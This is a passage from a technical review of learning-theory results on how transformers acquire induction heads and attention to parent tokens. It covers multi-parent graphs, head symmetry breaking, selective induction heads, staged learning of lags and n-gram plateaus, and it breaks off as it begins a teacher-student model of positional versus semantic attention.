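The model reads a string of random length, with no upper limit, over an alphabet of d symbols. It must predict whether the string contains one particular symbol, the target, which it must learn from labelled examples. It has one layer, one head and no positional encoding. Each symbol has an attention score and an output weight, and the prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. The ideal solution gives the target nearly all the attention and an output weight of 2, and all other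 symbols an output weight of 0.

Suppose attention starts uniform and takes one gradient step of any size, and the output weights are then set to their best possible values. If the alphabet has nine or more symbols, then for any initial output weights chosen without knowledge of the target, there is some target on which the error stays above a fixed constant. Training only the attention or only the output weights fails in the same sense. The cause is again that the softmax gradient favours whatever is more useful than average. Here a symbol's usefulness depends on its output weight, so the attention gradient is unreliable until the output weights favour the target.

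The plan works if one output step is added at the beginning. Starting from zero weights, one step on the output, then one on attention, then further training of the output can reach any desired error. For a fixed error, on the order of d log d examples are enough. But the theorem requires a very large attention step. With 50 symbols, a target error of 0.01 and a first step of size 20, the attention step must be larger than 25,000. Like the single steps of Bietti and colleagues, it identifies a direction and replaces the rest of attention's training with one large move.

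Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained both layers together by ordinary gradient descent. With 50 symbols, attention began to favour the target at about step 31, after the output weights had separated, and was nearly saturated by step 127. They then compared training plans on six tasks. On an in-context bigram task, with a first layer fixed to the previous token, the average test accuracies over 50 runs were:

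| Training plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.26 |
| Output only | 0.16 |
| Attention only | 0.02 |

The pattern did not hold for one of the six tasks, in which a model with four heads had to check for two symbols at once. Training attention alone reached 0.94, about the same as the three-phase plan at 0.93, while joint training reached 0.99. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights already point in the right direction. If so, the order of training matters less in wide models, such as large transformers.

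The theorem undermines proofs that would train attention first, against an arbitrary output layer. It doesn't apply to the sequence used by Bietti and colleagues, which begins by training the output matrix. Other proofs replace that step with a favourable start. Nichani and colleagues and *What One Cannot, Two Can* train first-layer attention before anything else, but they don't conflict with the theorem because they start with a correct output rule and a second layer that slightly favours the right match. *How Transformers Get Rich* similarly starts all its weights at a small positive value, which gives the first layer a signal of the right sign.

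## Graphs with several parents, and parents whose distance varies

The proofs so far assume that each token has at most one parent, so one first-layer head is enough. If a token depends on two earlier tokens, the obvious solution is to use two heads, one for each parent. But gradient descent keeps the heads identical if they start that way and the rest of the network treats their outputs alike. Swapping them does not change the loss, so they receive the same gradient at every step.

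Two identical heads are no more useful than one. If both put half their attention on lag 1 and half on lag 2, they return the same average after "A B" as after "B A", so the second layer cannot distinguish the two contexts.

### One head per parent

Nichani and colleagues extend their task to graphs in which every position has either no parents or exactly k. The transition table now gives a distribution for each combination of k parent tokens. Their construction has k heads in the first layer, each of which copies one parent.

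The final position T copies the parents of position T + 1, whose token the model must predict, instead of its own. If the parents are at lags 1 and 2, the final position attends to itself and one token back, while every other position attends one and two tokens back. A full position-position block can represent this exception in a single row, but one set of relative lags shared by all positions cannot.

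The second layer compares the k copies one by one, so an earlier position scores β times the number of parents that match. As β grows, the attention weight concentrates on positions that match on all k parents, and the model predicts from the tokens there. Positions that match on all but one parent are common, so β must be fairly large. With ten equally likely tokens and three independent parents, on average 1 position in 1,000 matches on all three and 27 match on exactly two. At β = 3.3, the 27 positions together still receive as much weight as the one full match.

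Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on three graphs with several parents. In two of them, the parents were the previous two and the previous three tokens. In the third, position i depended on positions i − 1 and (i − 1)/2, rounded down, so the distance to the second parent grew along the sequence. On all three graphs, each first-layer head learned to attend to a different parent. The weights had to start at small random values, with a standard deviation of 0.01, because starting them at zero, as in the single-parent experiments, would have kept the heads identical. Nichani and colleagues left the proof to future work, since it would have to track how tiny initial differences between the heads grow until each attends to a different parent.

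### A separate target for each head

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the training objective. Their model is a single attention layer whose scores depend only on position, and each token can attend only to strictly earlier tokens. If every head maximises the same mutual information with the child, all heads attend to the most informative parent. They call this head collapse and observed it on a 10-token graph with two parents per child, where both heads learned the same attention map and missed the other parent.

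Their solution is a different score for each head. Let π_h(y | x) be the probability that a child is y when its parent number h is x, averaged over the other parents. This is the marginal kernel of parent h. For a known transition table, the version of the score based on KL divergence is

I_h(i, j) = Σ μ(x) π_h(y | x) log[P(x, y) / (μ(x)μ(y))]

where μ is again the long-run frequency and P(x, y) is the probability that position j holds x while position i holds y. Cheng and colleagues call this kernel-guided mutual information. It can be rewritten as

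I_h(i, j) = I(tᵢ; parent h) − KL(μπ_h ‖ P)

The first term is the ordinary mutual information between the child and parent h, which doesn't depend on j. The second term penalizes the difference between the pair (j, i) and a real pair of parent h and child. This penalty is zero at parent h, so no other position can score higher. The argument doesn't need the data processing inequality, which fails to rank the parents when there are several.

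In the training objective, these scores replace the mutual information used in the single-parent form. The scores break the symmetry, so all heads can start at zero. For K heads and sequences of length T, the bound on the number of gradient steps grows as KT² log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best positions. In the experiments, training time was indeed proportional to T² log T and to 1/Δ.

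The method assumes that the marginal kernels differ, which excludes rules in which only the combination of parents matters. Suppose a two-state token has two independent parents, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is usually 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Both marginal kernels are then uniform, so neither parent is informative alone and every score at the parents is zero.

The theorem guarantees the right parents only for the KL version. For the chi-squared version, the score is Σ π_h(y | x)P(x, y)/μ(y) − 1. This is the score g from the single-parent proof, with the marginal kernel in place of the transition table, so it is more closely related to next-token training. But it can still cause collapse. Take two equally common states and a child that matches its strong parent 80% of the time and its weak parent 60% of the time:

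| Head meant for | Position attended | Chi-squared score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong parent | Strong parent | 0.36 | 0.193 |
| Strong parent | Weak parent | 0.12 | 0.101 |
| Weak parent | Strong parent | 0.12 | −0.085 |
| Weak parent | Weak parent | 0.04 | 0.020 |

Under the chi-squared score, both heads favor the strong parent even though the two marginal kernels differ, while under the KL score each head favors its own parent. The chi-squared score does not always make the heads collapse onto the same parent. In a three-state experiment by Cheng and colleagues, both versions recovered the whole graph.

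The larger limitation is that the scores require each parent's marginal kernel before the model has learned which position the parent occupies. To estimate the kernels, Cheng and colleagues append K random tokens to each training sequence, followed by one token drawn from the table with those K tokens as its parents. For K = 1, this is the prediction target that Nichani and colleagues use. For larger K, the order of the added tokens identifies the parent each head should attend to. The KL runs that produced their attention maps used the exact scores, not estimates. The theorem therefore shows that attention can recover a graph with several parents when each head has its own target, but not how next-token prediction would divide the parents among the heads.

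If a token has fewer parents than there are heads, a spare head can attend to the same parent as another head or spread its attention over unrelated positions. One test with two heads showed both behaviors in tokens with a single parent, the first for some tokens and the second for another.

### A feed-forward layer that selects the parents

Chen and colleagues stay closer to ordinary training. They minimise the usual cross-entropy loss on in-context chains whose parents lie at a fixed set of lags, which the model has to learn. They add an empty position at the end of the sequence so that the same lags work in every row, including the one that makes the prediction.

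The model has four parts:

1. Each first-layer head has one trainable number per lag, in a window of M lags. With enough training it copies the token at a single lag.
2. A feed-forward layer has one coefficient c_S for each set S of up to D heads. When every head copies a single token, S adds c_S² to the similarity of two positions if all the tokens copied by the heads in S match, and nothing otherwise.
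3. Normalisation divides the similarity by the sum of all the c_S². It therefore stays between 0 and 1, and the sets compete for a fixed total.
4. The second attention layer multiplies the similarity by a trainable number a, applies the softmax and averages the tokens at the attended positions.

With the second part, a set of three parents counts only if all three match, so partial matches are harmless. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, a position that matches on two of the three still gets two thirds of the full score.

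Training runs in three stages by gradient flow, on the feed-forward coefficients, then the lag numbers, then a. In the first stage, the share of one set S* approaches 1 exponentially fast. S* maximises a modified chi-squared mutual information:

Ĩ(S) = E[(Σ μ(y | z)²/μ(y) − 1) · μ(z)]

where z is the combination of tokens at the lags in S, and the sum runs over possible next tokens y. The first factor measures how much z changes the prediction, and the second is the long-run frequency of z. Without the second factor, adding irrelevant lags to the true parents would cost nothing. The factor arises because second-layer attention is almost uniform early in training. A rare combination matches few positions, so its set has little effect on the prediction and receives a small gradient.

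However, this penalty can also exclude real parents. Consider two chains with two states, both with parents at lags 1 and 2. In the first, if the last two tokens agree, the next one matches them with probability 0.9; if they differ, it matches the token at lag 2 with probability 0.6. In the second, the next token is 0 with probability 0.8 if the last two agree and 1 with probability 0.8 if they differ. The scores are:

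| Chain | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lags 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents add up | 0.180 | 0.231 | 0.127 | 0.206 |
| Only the combination matters | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

For the second chain, the model selects both parents, which the marginal kernels of Cheng and colleagues could not do. For the first, it selects only lag 2, even in long sequences where using both lags would give better predictions, because the score does not include the sequence length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S* need not be the true parent set and give conditions under which it is.

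In the second stage, each head in S* concentrates on its own lag, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time. In the third stage, a grows until it reaches (log L)/8, where L is the sequence length. The final model differs from exact matching on S* by at most order L^(−1/8), so halving this bound requires a sequence 256 times as long. With a single parent, the result recovers the one by Nichani and colleagues, without requiring the last token to be uniformly random.

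The proof's main weakness is that it assumes head 1 already favours lag 1 when training starts, head 2 favours lag 2, and so on. With three heads and three lags, the condition implies that each head starts with at least 98.8% of its attention on its own lag, although Chen and colleagues describe it as "slightly breaking the symmetry". The second stage therefore strengthens a specialisation that is almost complete before training begins. Cheng and colleagues make a related criticism, that the feed-forward layer, rather than attention, learns the graph in this model.

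Training is also slow. The second stage lasts for a time of order L/a(0), divided by the gap in Ĩ between S* and the next-best set. Since a(0) must be at most of order L^(−3/2), the stage takes a time of at least order L^(5/2).

In a simulation with parents at lags 1 and 2, the coefficient for the correct pair dominated within a few epochs. One head then learned to copy only the token at lag 1, and another only the token at lag 2. The third head barely changed because the feed-forward layer was already not using its output. Chen and colleagues argue that the same stages should arise even when the parts are not trained in a prescribed order, because they converge at very different speeds. They report similar convergence when they train all the parts together.

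### Several parents in one head

Separate heads are not strictly necessary, because a single head can preserve the order of the tokens at lags 1 and 2 by giving them unequal weights. Equal weights would lose the order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses unequal weights to represent chains of any order k with two layers of one head each. The first-layer head attends to lags 1 to k with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on. For k = 2, the weights are 1/4 on lag 1 and 3/4 on lag 2, so the context "A B" gives 3/4 A and 1/4 B, while "B A" gives the reverse.

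The final position again needs separate treatment, because its context must include its own token. Earlier constructions handled this with a second head or a third layer, but this one uses an MLP. The most distant of the k tokens always has more than two thirds of the weight, so a suitable threshold isolates it. The MLP then subtracts that token and adds the current one, which gives the last k tokens in the same format. The second layer compares the normalised contexts, whose similarity is 1 only if they match exactly. The number of parameters does not depend on k.

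Longer contexts are harder to distinguish, though. Two contexts that have no repeated tokens and differ only in the most recent token have a similarity of 0.9 for k = 2, 0.989 for k = 3 and 0.99986 for k = 5. To give a full match just e times the weight of such a near miss, the second layer must multiply the similarity by 10, 91 and 7,381. With a separate head for each parent, a multiplier of 1 would be enough at any k. So the network can be small, but some of its weights may have to become very large, and it needs more numerical precision as k grows.

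The fact that a network can represent a solution therefore doesn't tell us what it will learn. Training might find separate heads, unequal weights, a mixture, or a solution that ignores a parent. *What One Cannot, Two Can* states that its construction does not guarantee success by gradient descent. There is some encouraging evidence at k = 3, where a trained network with one head per layer developed first-layer attention that rose steadily from lag 1 to lag 3 and was almost zero beyond. This matches the attention pattern in the construction, but rising weights alone do not show that the MLP also works as the construction requires.

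### A different lag in each sequence

All these models learn one graph and apply it to every sequence, but in language, which earlier word matters depends on the sentence. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a simple version of this problem by reversing the usual task. The transition table is the same in every sequence, so the network can store it in its weights. The lag varies between sequences. It is drawn from a fixed set, and every token in the sequence depends on the token that many positions back, so the model must infer the lag from the context.

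An ideal predictor calculates how likely the whole sequence is under each lag, then averages the lags' predictions, weighted by those likelihoods. A network could instead treat the sequence as a general higher-order chain and count what followed each combination of earlier tokens, but this would need much more data. With ten possible tokens and a maximum lag of 3, it would have to estimate 10,000 probabilities, one for each combination of three tokens and the token that follows.

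The construction of D'Angelo and colleagues approximates this with three attention layers. In the first, the position-position block restricts attention to the allowed lags. The token-token block holds the logarithm of the transition table P. Since the softmax exponentiates these logarithms, position i attends to the token at lag k with weight

P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₖ) / Σ P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₗ), summed over the allowed lags l

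This is the probability that lag k produced tᵢ, based on that token alone and a uniform prior over lags. The first layer needs both content and position to compute it, so a model that keeps only the position-position block, like the one in the single-parent proof, could not do so.

The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence. In the third layer, the final position attends to the token at the lag with the highest average and passes it to the output layer, which looks up the next-token distribution in the stored table. D'Angelo and colleagues call this a selective induction head.

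In a two-state chain that keeps its state with probability 0.8 and has possible lags of 1 and 2, a token is informative only if it matches exactly one of its two candidate parents. The matching lag then gets probability 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. Otherwise, each gets 0.5. The average probabilities for lags 1 and 2 are 0.536 and 0.464 when the true lag is 1, and 0.41 and 0.59 when it is 2. Lag 2 is easier to recognise because it produces two independent interleaved chains, so neighbouring tokens match only by chance, whereas under lag 1, tokens two apart are also related.

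For this chain, the averages contain all the evidence an ideal predictor would use. Each informative token changes the log-likelihood ratio by ln 4 and the difference between the summed probabilities by 0.6, so the two are proportional. But attention computes an average, not a sum, so to become more confident in longer sequences, the third layer would have to multiply the averages by a number that grows with the length. Trained networks learned a large multiplier, which makes the choice of lag nearly all-or-nothing. This is close to optimal once the sequence is long enough to identify the lag.

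The method works only if the true lag has the highest average. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that it does in simpler cases, such as two possible lags, and check it numerically in others, but they do not prove it in general.

They then trained three-layer networks on sequences of 128 tokens, with fresh data at every step. Both disentangled and ordinary transformers performed about as well as the construction and had the same attention patterns. Two-layer attention-only networks could not solve the task. The three-layer networks also handled sets of lags with gaps between them. This is good evidence that training finds something close to the construction, but it is not a proof about gradient descent.

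The number of heads in the second layer determines how much of the sequence the construction can use. The first layer stores the evidence for lag k at position i in coordinate i − k, so the evidence for lag 2 at position 10 and for lag 1 at position 9 would both go to coordinate 8. With three consecutive lags, each second-layer head reads only every third position to keep such evidence apart, and three heads are needed to cover the whole sequence. With one head, the same construction uses only about 42 of the 125 available transitions in a 128-token sequence. For two lags, a different third layer avoids this loss, and one head was enough in the experiments.

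### A different lag for each token

The construction loses data with a single head because of how it stores its evidence. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives each lag its own coordinate, using vectors that depend only on relative position. The evidence for lag 2, for example, goes to the same coordinate wherever the token is in the sequence. One head can then average over the whole sequence, and three layers with one head each are enough for any number of lags.

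Their task is also more general. Each sequence has its own set of weights over the possible lags, and every token draws its lag at random according to those weights. If the weights are 0.7 for lag 1 and 0.3 for lag 2, about 70% of the tokens depend on their predecessor and the rest on the token before that. The transition table is again the same everywhere. The best prediction is no longer a choice between lags but a mixture:

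P(next token = y) = Σ λ_g π(y | token at lag g), summed over g

where λ_g is the weight of lag g. For ten possible tokens and three lags, a single chain of this kind has 92 free parameters, compared with 9,000 for a general third-order chain.

The ideal predictor uses the average of λ over all the possibilities consistent with the sequence, but that average has no closed form. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore consider an iterative method, mirror descent, which in this case multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The gradient comes from the log-likelihood of the sequence. If all m weights start at 1/m, the gradient for lag g is

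m · Σ π(tᵢ | tᵢ₋g) / Σ π(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₕ)

where the outer sum runs over positions i and the sum in the denominator over lags h. Each term is the same probability that the first layer of the selective induction head computes. After one step, the estimated weights are a softmax of these sums, and a softmax is what the third attention layer already applies.

The two constructions follow the same formula and differ mainly in the size of the multiplier. A large multiplier selects one lag, as the first task requires, while a moderate one produces a mixture. In the third layer, the attention weights are the estimates of λ, and the multiplier acts as the learning rate of mirror descent.

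D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the one-step estimate is a first-order approximation to the ideal predictor. It can be very accurate when there is little evidence. Suppose there are two lags and the sequence contains a single informative token, whose transition probability is 0.8 from lag 1 and 0.2 from lag 2. If all weightings are equally likely beforehand, the ideal estimate of lag 1's weight is 0.6, and one step with a learning rate of 1/3 gives 0.599.

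One step of mirror descent can't fully use the evidence in a long sequence. If a sequence uses only lag 1, the ideal estimate of that lag's weight approaches 1 as the sequence grows. But the construction applies a softmax to averages, so with any fixed multiplier it always leaves some weight on the other lags. A larger multiplier would reduce this error but distort the estimates for sequences that mix lags. Further steps can correct the weights, and deeper trained networks performed about as well as mirror descent with several steps.

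Three-layer networks trained from scratch matched the one-step construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition table. As with the selective induction head, there is a proof that suitable weights exist, and training found similar ones in experiments, but no theorem shows that training will find them. Matching performance is weaker evidence of what the deeper networks compute, since another iterative method could reach similar predictions.

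## The order in which heads learn different offsets

Proofs for several parents make the heads differ by assigning each one its own target or favoured lag in advance. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) found that without such an assignment, all the heads first learn the same lags, those with the strongest influence on the next token. The heads then switch one at a time to lags with weaker influence.

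### A chain with strong and weak lags

In their task, each token depends on the previous w tokens, whose lags fall into h groups. The next-token probabilities are

softmax(Σₖ Mₖ x̄ₖ), summed over the groups k

where x̄ₖ is the average of the one-hot vectors of the tokens in group k. The matrix Mₖ turns this average into a score for every possible next token. In the main runs, w is 12 and the groups are lags 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, counted back from the token to be predicted. Each Mₖ is a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by a strength, which is 28.9 for the first group, 17 for the second and 10 for the third. With 50 possible tokens, the three groups typically change a token's score by about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7.

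The matrices are the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights and doesn't need to compare contexts. One attention layer with h heads is enough. Head k spreads its attention evenly over group k, which requires only the position-position block. Its value matrix, which transforms the average of the attended tokens, equals Mₖ. Summing the heads' outputs and applying a softmax gives the right probabilities.

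### All heads together, then one at a time

Yüksel and colleagues trained a transformer with one block and three heads on 9,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The attention developed as follows:

| Training step | Attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform in all three heads |
| 60 | All three heads on lags 1–4, with a little left on lags 5–8 |
| 300 | Two heads on lags 1–4, one on lags 5–8 |
| 1,000 | One head on each group |

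In the competitive phase, the first part of training, all the heads learn the same pattern. In the cooperative phase that follows, one head moves to the next group while the others adjust their value matrices to cancel the errors this causes.

Yüksel and colleagues also trained transformers that saw only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, to see what the full network could predict at each stage. The full network's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model, moving away from each shorter model as the network began to use the next group of tokens. The network therefore seems to learn each attention pattern together with its matrix, since attending to the right tokens would not have produced this match if the network had not also learned how to use them.

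The order depends on strength rather than distance. When the most distant group had the largest matrix, the heads learned that group first, and the stages were generally even easier to see. The stages also appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, with two blocks, and without weight decay.

Further tests used three groups of two lags and a simplified model without an MLP, layer normalisation or residual connections. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, the model learned in three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages began to overlap. When the groups were equally strong, there were only two stages. Chance determined which group the model learned first, and it then learned the other two at the same time.

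Smaller random starting values for the attention scores slowed learning. When all the scores started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical, so the model learned one group and made no further progress.

The model also learned in fewer stages when it had less training data. With 600 sequences, it attended mainly to the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after its value matrices had begun to fit noise. At its lowest validation loss, a model trained on little data resembled one with a shorter context. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that early stopping may in effect limit the context to a length that the data can support. This is plausible because the third group's squared strength is only about an eighth of the first group's, but they tested it only on this task. The stages also appeared when every batch was new, so limited data doesn't cause them.

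### The loss as a tensor factorisation

To analyse the two phases, Yüksel and colleagues replace the chain with a regression problem in which the tokens are independent random vectors. Each group contains a single position, and we number the positions so that position k belongs to group k. The target is Σₖ Mₖxₖ plus noise. Each head in the model has a value matrix and one trainable attention score per position, and the prediction is the sum of the heads' outputs.

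Since the tokens are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the average squared error splits into one term per position:

loss = ½ Σᵢ ‖Gᵢ − Pᵢ‖² + a constant due to the noise

Here Gᵢ is the matrix the target applies to position i, which is Mᵢ for the first h positions and zero for the rest. Pᵢ is the matrix the model applies to position i, which is the sum over heads of each head's value matrix times its attention on that position. The squared norm ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

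The matrices G₁, G₂, … form a stack, called a tensor, and each head contributes one matrix multiplied by a list of position weights. Training therefore becomes a tensor factorisation, in which the model approximates the tensor by a sum of h such terms. The softmax makes the weights in each list nonnegative and sum to 1. Yüksel and colleagues assume that the matrices Mₖ all have different strengths ‖Mₖ‖ and are orthogonal to each other, meaning that the products of any two matrices' corresponding entries sum to zero.

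### Two heads, from competition to cooperation

The two-head case can be worked out by hand. Let ‖M₁‖ = 2 and ‖M₂‖ = 1, with ten positions. If the value matrices start at zero, the initial loss, excluding noise, is ½(4 + 1) = 2.5.

Suppose first that the heads are identical. Starting from uniform attention, both value matrices grow towards a multiple of M₁ + M₂. The attention on position i then changes in proportion to ‖Gᵢ‖² minus its average over all positions. This difference is 3.5 for position 1, 0.5 for position 2 and −0.5 for each of the others. The strength is squared because a strong matrix makes up more of the learned value matrix, and applying the learned value matrix to its position also helps more.

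Position 1's lead grows until both heads attend only to it, each with the value matrix M₁/2. The loss is now 0.5, all of it from position 2. Yüksel and colleagues prove that any number of identical heads converge to this state if two orderings hold at the start. Position 1 must have at least as much attention as any other position, and the value matrix must overlap with M₁ at least as much as with any other Mₖ, with each overlap weighted by the strength of that Mₖ. Training preserves both orderings, and no other stationary state satisfies them.

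This state is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some directions. No error is left at position 1, and a softmax that puts all its weight on one position passes no gradient to the others. Training can leave this state only if the heads differ slightly and at least one still puts some attention on position 2.

Now let head 2 put a share b of its attention on position 2 and the rest on position 1, while head 1 stays on position 1. With value matrices V₁ and V₂, the prediction is exactly right if

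V₁ + (1 − b)V₂ = M₁ and bV₂ = M₂.

These equations have a solution for every b above zero:

| Share b of head 2 on position 2 | V₂ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5M₂ | M₁ − 4M₂ |
| 0.5 | 2M₂ | M₁ − M₂ |
| 0.8 | 1.25M₂ | M₁ − 0.25M₂ |
| 1 | M₂ | M₁ |

While head 2 still attends partly to position 1, it wrongly applies M₂ there too, and head 1 learns the negative terms that cancel this error. Every row of the table predicts equally well, so the loss alone does not favour one head per parent.

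For the path out of the saddle, Yüksel and colleagues use an approximation in which head 1 adjusts its value matrix immediately. Write η for the amount of M₂ in V₂. With no attention on any third position, gradient flow gives

dη/dt = b − b²η

db/dt = 2b²(1 − b)²(η − b‖V₂‖²)

Suppose head 2 starts with V₂ = M₁/2 and b = 0.01. Then η initially grows at a rate of 0.01, but the rate for b contains the factor b², which is 0.0001. The value matrix therefore changes well before the attention does. In a numerical solution of the equations, b takes until about t = 70 to reach 2%, but passes 10% at about t = 91. If b started at 0.1%, the wait would be about ten times as long. The plateau and the sudden switch after it arise without any change in the data or the learning rate.

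In this example b settles at about 0.41, with V₂ ≈ 2.4M₂ and V₁ ≈ M₁ − 1.4M₂. The loss is then zero, so head 2 stops changing before b reaches 1. If head 2 also puts a little attention on a third position, a small error remains. As training removes this error, it also gradually reduces head 2's attention on position 1. Yüksel and colleagues prove that b then approaches 1 in the approximate system, but they don't bound how long this takes and note that it could be very long.

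### What the proof requires

The proof for the second head also requires that, among the positions still to be learned, position 2 starts with the most attention and M₂ has the largest strength-weighted overlap with V₂. The loss must also start below its value at the saddle. In the example, this means b < 2η/(1 + η²), which holds from about t = 0.5. Otherwise head 2 would attend to position 2 while still applying mostly M₁ there, which would increase the error.

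The theorem's larger limitations are that it assumes head 2 never returns to position 1, and that it applies to the approximation rather than to ordinary gradient flow on all the weights. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the full system stays close to the idealised one in each phase, but only for a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the initial distance between the two. In the two-head example, the wait at the saddle grows as 1/b, so when b is small, the guarantee can cover the whole departure only if the actual heads start extremely close to their idealised values.

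For the third and later heads, the proof assumes the moving head puts exactly zero attention on the positions other heads have taken over, apart from position 1. A softmax with finite scores never gives exactly zero, but Yüksel and colleagues expect the proof to extend to small nonzero values. For now, the theorems cover each phase separately and do not form a single proof that training goes from a random start to one head per parent.

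Simulations support the missing steps. With three heads, 40 positions and nearly uniform initial attention, the full equations went through the predicted stages. Yüksel and colleagues also ran the approximate equations from their idealised values at the start of the second and third stages, and the curves closely matched those of the full equations. The small transformer trained on the original chain developed the negative terms too. When one head learned a new group, the value matrices of heads still on the first group moved in the opposite direction. This is stronger evidence than the order of the stages alone, because many simpler accounts would predict that strong patterns are learned first, but not that the other heads would learn to subtract the new one.

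The result partly fills a gap in the work of Nichani and colleagues, who observed heads separating but did not prove it. However, the task is much easier than theirs, because the data fix the strengths of the lags and no second layer has to learn alongside the first.

### Why shorter n-grams have almost no gradient

In an n-gram model, each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, so a trigram model uses the last two. Varre and colleagues study the in-context version and show that a transformer that counts shorter n-grams is at a near-stationary point. The frequency plateau is the simplest case, and the same argument covers the later plateaus.

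Consider a trigram chain with two possible tokens, A and B. After A A, the next token is A with probability 0.9; after B A, it is A with probability 0.3. In the long run, three quarters of all As follow another A, so a model that looks only at the last token predicts A after A with probability

¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.75.

This is 0.15 too low after A A and 0.45 too high after B A. A A is three times as common as B A, so the errors cancel on average.

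The gradient is therefore zero, as at the frequency plateau, if a small weight change has the same effect on the log-probabilities after A A as after B A. A useful change would have to raise the probability of A in one context and lower it in the other, so its effect must depend on the token at lag 2.

In the network that Varre and colleagues construct, no small change to a single weight does this. At the frequency plateau, both heads are switched off. In the bigram version, the head for lag 1 copies the previous token, but the head for lag 2 is still off. The second layer gives almost no attention to positions whose previous token doesn't match, and a small change in such a position's score hardly affects its attention weight. The positions that matter therefore all have the same previous token, and the effect of a weight change depends only on that token.

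For a network that counts k-grams, where k is less than n, the bound on the gradient has two nonzero terms, so the network is only a near-stationary point. The first term comes from the error in estimating probabilities by counting and shrinks as sequences get longer. The second is of order T√c e^(−c), where T is the sequence length and c sets the size of the attention scores. For T = 32, increasing c from 5 to 10 reduces it about a hundredfold.

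The theorem describes the loss around these points, so it explains why training would slow down there but not why training reaches them. The two-head regression example explains more fully how training reaches and leaves such points, but for a different and simpler task.

### The stages on trigrams

Edelman and colleagues had seen such a sequence in 2024, when they trained an attention-only transformer with three heads per layer on in-context trigrams, with contexts of 200 tokens. Its predictions were first uniform, then close to token frequencies, then to bigram counts and finally to trigram counts, and its loss had plateaus and sudden drops. The uniform stage is the untrained network, and the frequency and bigram stages match the near-stationary points for k = 1 and k = 2. Varre and colleagues found the same agreement on 4-grams, where the test loss plateaued close to the losses of the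 shorter counting rules.

The trigram run used five possible tokens, sequences of 32 tokens and two first-layer heads in the simplified model from the theory. Both heads began with uniform attention. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token and the network predicted from bigrams. One head then shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the network began predicting from trigrams. An ordinary attention-only transformer behaved the same way.

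This closely resembles the competitive and cooperative phases, although here the network has to estimate a new table for every sequence. It differs slightly from the main construction of Varre and colleagues, in which the spare head outputs zero, but they note that several heads may also copy the same token, as long as none supplies a token from further back. This stage could not appear in Chen and colleagues' proof, because each of their heads already favours a different lag when training starts.

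It is less clear why lag 1 comes first. The random tables treat both lags alike, so neither is the stronger parent on average, and a rule that uses only lag 2 can also be near-stationary under some additional assumptions. One plausible reason is that matching on lag 1 takes only one copying head. The final position already contains its own token, so the network only has to compare it with the copies that a previous-token head makes at earlier positions. To match on lag 2 alone, the final position needs a copy from one back, while the earlier positions need copies from two back. With attention patterns that are the same at every position, this takes two different heads, and neither is useful without the other.

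In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, models with a single head did no better than bigrams. This fits the idea that the last stage needs a second head, but the limit is not general. The one-head construction with unequal weights can represent trigrams, though it needs an MLP, which these models lacked.

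## Positional or semantic attention: a solvable model with a critical amount of data

In the regression model of Yüksel and colleagues, heads can attend only by position, as in the first layers of most of the earlier proofs. An ordinary head can also respond to what the tokens are, and with limited data it is not obvious which strategy fits better. Cui and colleagues studied a single head that can do both, on a task where both help, and found that it switches from position to content at a critical amount of training data.

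### The teacher and the student

A fixed attention layer with random weights, the teacher, generates the training targets. A second layer, the student, trains to reproduce them. Each sequence has two tokens, and there is no causal mask, so each token attends to itself and the other. The tokens are independent random vectors with d normally distributed entries of variance 0.25.

The teacher has a content vector q* with d random entries. It reduces each token xᵢ to a single content number, cᵢ = q*·xᵢ/√d, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score for a pair of tokens is the product cᵢcⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Token 1 therefore gives itself the weight

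1 / (1 + e^(−c₁(c₁ − c₂)))

The teacher then mixes these content-based weights with a fixed matrix A:

target attention = (1 − w) · softmax(ccᵀ) + w · A

At w = 0 the task is purely semantic, and at w = 1 it is purely positional. In the main example, A gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. For w = 0.3 this leads to targets such as these:

| c₁ | c₂ | Content-based weight of token 1 on itself | Target weight |
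|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

"Positional" therefore means something simpler here than a previous-token head. It is a fixed preference for a token's own position.

The student has one trainable vector q and computes hᵢ = q·(xᵢ + pᵢ)/√d for each token, where pᵢ is a positional vector. Its score for a pair of tokens is hᵢhⱼ. The vector q serves as both the query and key weights, so the score matrix qqᵀ has rank one. The two positional vectors are opposites, p₂ = −p₁, and all entries of p₁ are equal. The student has no value matrix, so it can only change how it mixes the tokens. Training minimises the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, plus a penalty on the size of q.

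The student has to use a single vector, q, for both strategies. If q points along p₁, h₁ tends to be positive and h₂ negative, whatever the tokens are, and each token attends more to itself. If q points along q*, h₁ and h₂ follow the teacher's content numbers.

### From a thousand weights to three numbers

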